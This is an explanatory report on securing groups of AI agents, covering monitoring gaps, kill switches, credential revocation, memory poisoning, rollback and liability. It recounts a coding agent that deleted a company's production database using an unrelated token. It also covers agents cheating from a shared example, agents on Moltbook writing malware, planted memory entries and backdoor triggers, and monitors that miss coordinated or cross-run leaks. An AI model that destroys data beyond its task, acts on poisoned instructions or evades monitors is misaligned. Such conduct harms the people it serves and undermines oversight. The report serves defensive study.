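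Giving the approvers different evidence is probably better than looking for models that reason differently. Hossain and colleagues found that small open-weight models shared few errors with the leading ones, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. For the new supplier, one approver could be ordinary software that compares the account with the signed contract, another a model that reads the correspondence, and the third a clerk who phones a number from the contract. White text in an email might mislead the model, but it wouldn't affect the software or the phone call. Agreement among any number of agents also doesn't mean that the clerk authorised the payment, and *MasDrift* builds this distinction into its scoring.

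### What monitoring one agent at a time misses

Mallah, writing for the Future of Life Institute, argues that monitors that watch agents separately are "by structural design" unable to detect harm that arises from interactions between agents. Improving these monitors wouldn't help, because no single agent's record contains the evidence. A framework that certifies agents only individually would then certify a dangerous system as secure. Mallah gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents created a religion, hired people outside normal channels and wrote malware, none of which their designers had intended. Mallah adds that nobody has a validated method for predicting or detecting this kind of coordination.

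The argument fits the leaked account number well. The reader's log shows an answer to a colleague and the mail agent's log shows a reply to a supplier, and both look like thousands of harmless records. The argument fits Vaid's cheating less well, because each cheating agent broke a written rule and a monitor could have caught the violation from that agent's code alone. But such a monitor would miss that the cheating had a common source, so a company might correct 50 agents one by one and leave the example in the shared file for the next 50.

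One reply is that a company can limit group harm without detecting it. Much of this reply comes from Mallah, who recommends capping how many new agents an agent may start, limiting how fast agents can make requests, dividing the network, and applying fixed controls outside the model before any AI supervisor. The $20,000 daily ceiling on payments to new accounts is one such control, provided it applies to the agents' combined payments. If each of 40 agents had its own $20,000 ceiling, the company could lose $800,000 in a day.

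The company can also restrict what passes between the reader and the mail agent. The reader's tool could answer only yes or no to the question "Is this the account on file?" instead of giving out account numbers. An honest supplier could still confirm its details, but a thief would have to guess. With eight-digit numbers and a limit of 100 questions a day for each supplier, trying every possibility would take more than 2,000 years. Both limits work without anyone having to decide which agent is misbehaving.

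These limits apply only to channels the company knows about, and OpenAI didn't know at first that its package service had become a message board. The limits also make teamwork less useful, because the agents share information to do things that none could do alone. Still, for money and for data the company can list, a limit on the group is easier to test than a claim about how 40 agents will behave together.

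### When no agent is at fault

Some harm has no obvious total to cap. Suppose one agent pays invoices with early-payment discounts first, a second holds any invoice with incomplete paperwork, and a third stops payments when the day's budget runs out. Small suppliers rarely offer discounts and often leave fields blank, so they are regularly paid six weeks late, and one goes out of business. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. The harm comes from many individually reasonable steps, so investigators can't find a decisive one.

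The company could have caught the problem by measuring how long suppliers of each size wait for payment, but somebody would have had to think of that measure first. The alternative is to test the whole group of agents together and look for anything unwelcome. Reid and colleagues recommend this, but warn that the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents and that the same starting point can lead to different results. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 simulated working days without serious harm to show that the group causes it on fewer than one day in 100, and it would have to start again whenever it added an agent.

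Some violations can be detected only by comparing runs. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If it offers different times depending on whether a busy slot is a confidential job interview, its choice leaks information about the interview, even though each offer looks fine by itself. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every violation of this kind. None of the six commercial and research guardrails they surveyed compares runs.

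The proof concerns a single agent, but a group of agents can leak information in the same way. Checking a group for leaks by comparing runs requires repeating every agent's work with one fact changed. That is feasible for a test of one invoice, but much harder for a live system that handles 2,000 a day.

It is also unclear where to enforce a rule about the group. Inside one company, the best places are the systems that all the agents have to use, such as the payment system and the mail server, because they can count totals without identifying which agent is at fault. Reid and colleagues suggest making a named person or role responsible for the outcome in advance, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding that agent. But if the reading agent belongs to the company, the mail agent to a contractor and the payment agent to the bank, no single system handles all their traffic, and no single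 organisation can set a limit for the whole group. Anthropic has begun studying how agents interact, but says it is still very uncertain what this will look like at scale.

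## Stopping an agent and undoing the damage

Suppose that, despite all these limits, a thief uses an email to take control of the invoice agent at 9:00 and copies an access token that the bank accepts. At 9:10 a monitor raises an alarm and a clerk shuts the agent down. The agent makes about 14 tool calls a minute, so it has made about 140 by then. But the stolen token works for another hour, and the thief can use it without the agent. At the agent's pace, the thief could make about 830 more calls.

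This is why OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its credentials as separate operations. A token may still be valid at another service after the agent's task ends, and revoking a token doesn't stop work already under way. The bank can check the signature and expiry time in many tokens without contacting the company, so it may not find out that the company has cancelled one. The company can notify the bank directly, or the bank can ask the company's server about each request, which is slower. If neither happens, the cancelled token keeps working at the bank until it expires, and a thief's script could use it much faster than the agent could.

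### Six steps for the invoice agent

1. Detect the problem and work out when it began, because that time determines how much the company has to check.
2. Stop the invoice agent and every sub-agent working for it.
3. Revoke their credentials, and stop the company's server from issuing new ones.
4. Check the bank, the mail server and the supplier database for anything the agent or the thief completed.
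5. Repair the records, cancel payments that haven't gone out, and warn the suppliers affected.
6. Fix the cause and restart, after checking which invoices were half finished. If the agent stopped after scheduling a payment but before filing the invoice, it might pay the same invoice twice.

The second and third steps should happen together. OpenAI advises companies to revoke the narrowest authority that will contain the problem, decide in advance who will respond, and practise the response before giving an agent broad autonomy.

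### Salesloft Drift: revoking too little, too late

Drift, a product of the sales-software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. It held OAuth tokens for its customers' other systems, including the customer database Salesforce. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder entered Salesloft's code repositories in March 2025, later reached Drift's cloud systems, and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the intruder used the tokens between August 8 and 18 to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations.

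Stopping the chat agent wouldn't have helped, because the intruder already had its tokens. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, reports that the intruder first logged in to the company's Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days learning how it was organised. On August 17, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens on August 20, and Cloudflare learned that it was affected on August 23. An alarm at the first login would have given Cloudflare more than four days to prevent the copying, but one ten minutes after the copying began would have been too late.

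Detection therefore failed first, and then revocation was incomplete. Salesloft initially said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. But on August 28, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on August 9 to read mail in a few accounts. Salesloft couldn't revoke the API keys that some customers used for other connections, so those customers had to do it themselves.

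Cloudflare also found 104 of its own API tokens in the text of the stolen support cases and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse. To cut off a thief, a company needs a list of every credential its agent held, and it has to search everything the agent could read for other credentials.

### PocketOS: no known way to restore

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) is the founder's account of how the company lost its database in April 2026. A coding agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential error. It tried to fix the error by deleting a storage volume, using a token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The volume contained the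 live database and its backups, and the agent deleted everything with one call in nine seconds.

Nobody could have detected the problem, stopped the agent or revoked the token in nine seconds. The missing step was repair, and more than 30 hours later the hosting provider, Railway, still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

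Railway then recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane confirming the recovery on April 27. In Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps off-site backups for disasters, but that the deletion had made backups look unavailable.

Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. A delay before deletion would have protected the data with either kind of token. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

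The invoice agent has a similar safeguard if it schedules payments for Friday, because the company can cancel them until then. The company could require at least 48 hours between scheduling and sending any payment to a new account, and prevent the agent from shortening the wait.

### Automatic shutdown

According to MeriTalk, Nitin Pillai of the security vendor Appgate warned at an event on December 2, 2026, that staff who investigate each alert may be too slow to prevent a theft. Appgate is developing a kill switch that would automatically quarantine an agent when it departs from its normal behaviour. Speakers also suggested keeping people in control of critical systems, where a false alarm could cause an unnecessary shutdown. OpenAI would automate only containment steps that the company has approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people.

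US officials disagree with one another about how closely people need to supervise agents, so the debate doesn't divide neatly between officials and vendors. Incentives probably explain some of the differences, since a vendor benefits from selling a kill switch, while the agency that runs a service has to explain outages.

An event that never happens in honest work is a better trigger for stopping an agent than unusual behaviour alone, which can occur in honest month-end work and be absent during a theft. For example, Salesloft told its customers after the theft that all Drift traffic should come from a published list of internet addresses, so a successful login with a Drift token from any other address is suspect. The company running the invoice agent could likewise suspend the agent's credential as soon as someone uses it from an unfamiliar server.

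With a less certain signal, the decision depends on costs. Let q be the share of alarms that are real, L the loss that a timely shutdown prevents, and C the cost of a needless one. Automatic shutdown is worthwhile on average if q × L is greater than (1 − q) × C, which means:

q > C / (C + L)

Suppose shutting down the invoice agent for an hour costs $100 in staff time, while a shutdown during a real attack saves $20,000. Automatic shutdown is then worthwhile even if only one alarm in 200 is real. If an agent controlled the pumps at a water plant, a needless shutdown might cost $500,000, as much as an attack would. At least half the alarms would then have to be real to justify automatic shutdown, which few monitors achieve when attacks are rare.

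The company can reduce C by stopping only some of the agent's work. It could automatically suspend payments to new accounts while the agent continues to match invoices, and let a clerk decide whether to stop anything else. This also makes the switch less useful to an attacker, who might otherwise learn what triggers it and stop all payments every morning with one email.

### Memory that survives a restart

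A restarted agent begins a new conversation but still reads its old notes. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplier document with a planted payment instruction that is valid only until June 30. The agent saves the instruction without the date and, on July 13, sends a payment to an obsolete account.

Chen and colleagues tested 310 cases of this kind on 24 combinations of model, harness and memory system. On average, the false entry stayed in memory in 84.2 percent of cases and led to the harmful outcome in 50.3 percent. The researchers then asked the agents to repair their memories, without telling them which entry was false. The agents removed or neutralised it in 86.3 percent of the poisoned cases, but they often lost legitimate memories as well. Only 56.1 percent of repairs dealt with the false entry and kept the legitimate memories, and this rate ranged from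 21 to 93 percent across combinations. The best and worst results both came from the same memory system, A-MEM, used with different harnesses and models, so a company has to test its own combination.

Deleting a false entry works well, but an investigator usually has to find it first. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that in its experiments, deleting the known entry corrected more than 90 percent of the responses the entry had corrupted.

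One way to clean up an agent's memory is to delete entries according to their source. *memorywire* (2026) compares seven clean-up procedures on a memory with 30 planted entries. Its score rewards removing false entries, keeping true ones and preventing the false ones from returning, so both doing nothing and erasing everything score zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources did best, scoring 0.64 out of 1. Scanning for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because a false statement can look ordinary. When a false instruction was embedded in a true note from a trusted source, no automatic method could remove it while sparing the true information. An agent that handles invoices would also lose a lot of useful information if it discarded everything from suppliers.

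Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, look for entries that behave unusually. Their system, DREAM, does this in three steps:

1. It adds a little random noise to the numerical version of each memory.
2. It scores how well each memory holds up, and treats those far below the average as suspect.
3. It gradually lowers the weight of suspect memories, so the agent retrieves them less often.

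This cut the success rate of backdoor attacks on a medical-records agent by more than 95 percent. In these attacks, a hidden phrase triggers a false memory. But the false entries stay in the agent's memory, and the method assumes that most memories are genuine. If a thief had written most of the notes about suppliers, the genuine ones might look unusual.

Marking a memory entry as invalid may not stop an agent from acting on it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems withdrawn policies and their replacements. One withdrawn policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000. None of the systems enforced the withdrawal in every case. Two returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one higher, though one of these did so only after a change of settings. Agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40 percent of trials. Shen and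 colleagues built a filter that checks whether an entry is still valid each time the agent reads it. The filter works if the memory system reveals that the entry was marked invalid or if the two entries plainly contradict each other.

False entries can also spread. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that they may survive in summaries, search indexes and copies, then reappear after an apparent clean-up. If the invoice agent has told the mail agent about a supplier's "new" account, the mail agent can repeat the false details even after the company has cleaned the invoice agent's memory. The company therefore has to check every agent that could have read the note before restarting any of them.

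Nobody has a general way to show that a restored agent is clean. A false note about one supplier may have no effect until that supplier sends an invoice, so successful tests with other suppliers prove little. The safest course is to erase the agent's memory and rebuild it from records the agent couldn't edit, such as signed contracts. The company could instead restore a copy from before the attack, but if the false note is three weeks old, it would lose what the agent learned from 42,000 invoices. It would also have to know when the attack began, and Salesloft took about five months to notice its intruder.

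### What rollback can restore

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action completely. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. The table applies these conditions to the invoice agent.

| What the agent did | What the company can undo | What may remain |
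|---|---|---|
| Changed a supplier's bank details | The change, from a saved record | Payments already sent to the wrong account |
| Scheduled a payment for Friday | The payment, until it goes out | A late payment to an honest supplier |
| Sent $4,800 to a thief | Nothing without the help of a bank or the recipient | The loss, if the thief has moved the money |
| Emailed one supplier's prices to another | Nothing | The recipient knows the prices |

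Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from reading data to effects that nobody can reverse. In their draft ratings, 62 percent of the tools only read data and 21 percent are in the irreversible class. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these ratings with help from an AI, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more severe. Whether an action is reversible often depends on who might have seen it and who can undo it.

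Restoring an old copy can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, it erased any edits a colleague had made after the agent's. Merging the versions kept those later edits if they were in different paragraphs from the agent's, but a person had to resolve edits that overlapped. Similarly, restoring last night's copy of a supplier database would remove any suppliers that clerks had added this morning.

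Rollback tools work best if they prepare for a reversal before acting. *CoAgent* (2026) divides each tool into three parts. The first saves whatever a reversal would need, the second performs the action, and the third can restore the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool copies its structure and contents. Payments and outside emails can't be reversed, so the system holds them until earlier work by other agents is final.

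*POLAR* (2026) describes two other designs. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions and has a separate agent undo them. Compensating actions may still leave much of the damage in place. The company can send a second email asking the supplier to delete the prices in the first, but the supplier has already seen them.

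*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined. Most of the systems it surveyed don't record which decisions and effects came from which memory. Without that record, a company can delete a false note about a supplier's account and still not know which payments relied on it.

### Who answers for the damage

OpenAI says the person or organisation that deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. This position benefits OpenAI because it sells models, but the law often starts from a similar one. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for incorrect fare information from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

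For business payments in the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code generally leaves the loss with the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The invoice agent paid the thief with a genuine credential, so its company would probably bear the loss and have to seek the money from someone other than the bank.

Dividing the blame is harder. In the PocketOS case, an Anthropic model running in Cursor's software chose the deletion. PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file, and Railway's interface carried out the deletion without a delay. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, has contacted lawyers, and leaves the model's share of the blame for later. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's token set-up was unclear, but attributes the deletion to the agent's interpretation of its task.

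AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else shares the fault. The law doesn't settle how much each party owes.

Contracts may settle that instead. Software vendors commonly cap their liability, often at a year's fees. If the company paid $20,000 a year for the invoice agent and lost $10 million through it, that cap could limit its claim against the vendor to $20,000, even if the vendor was mostly at fault.
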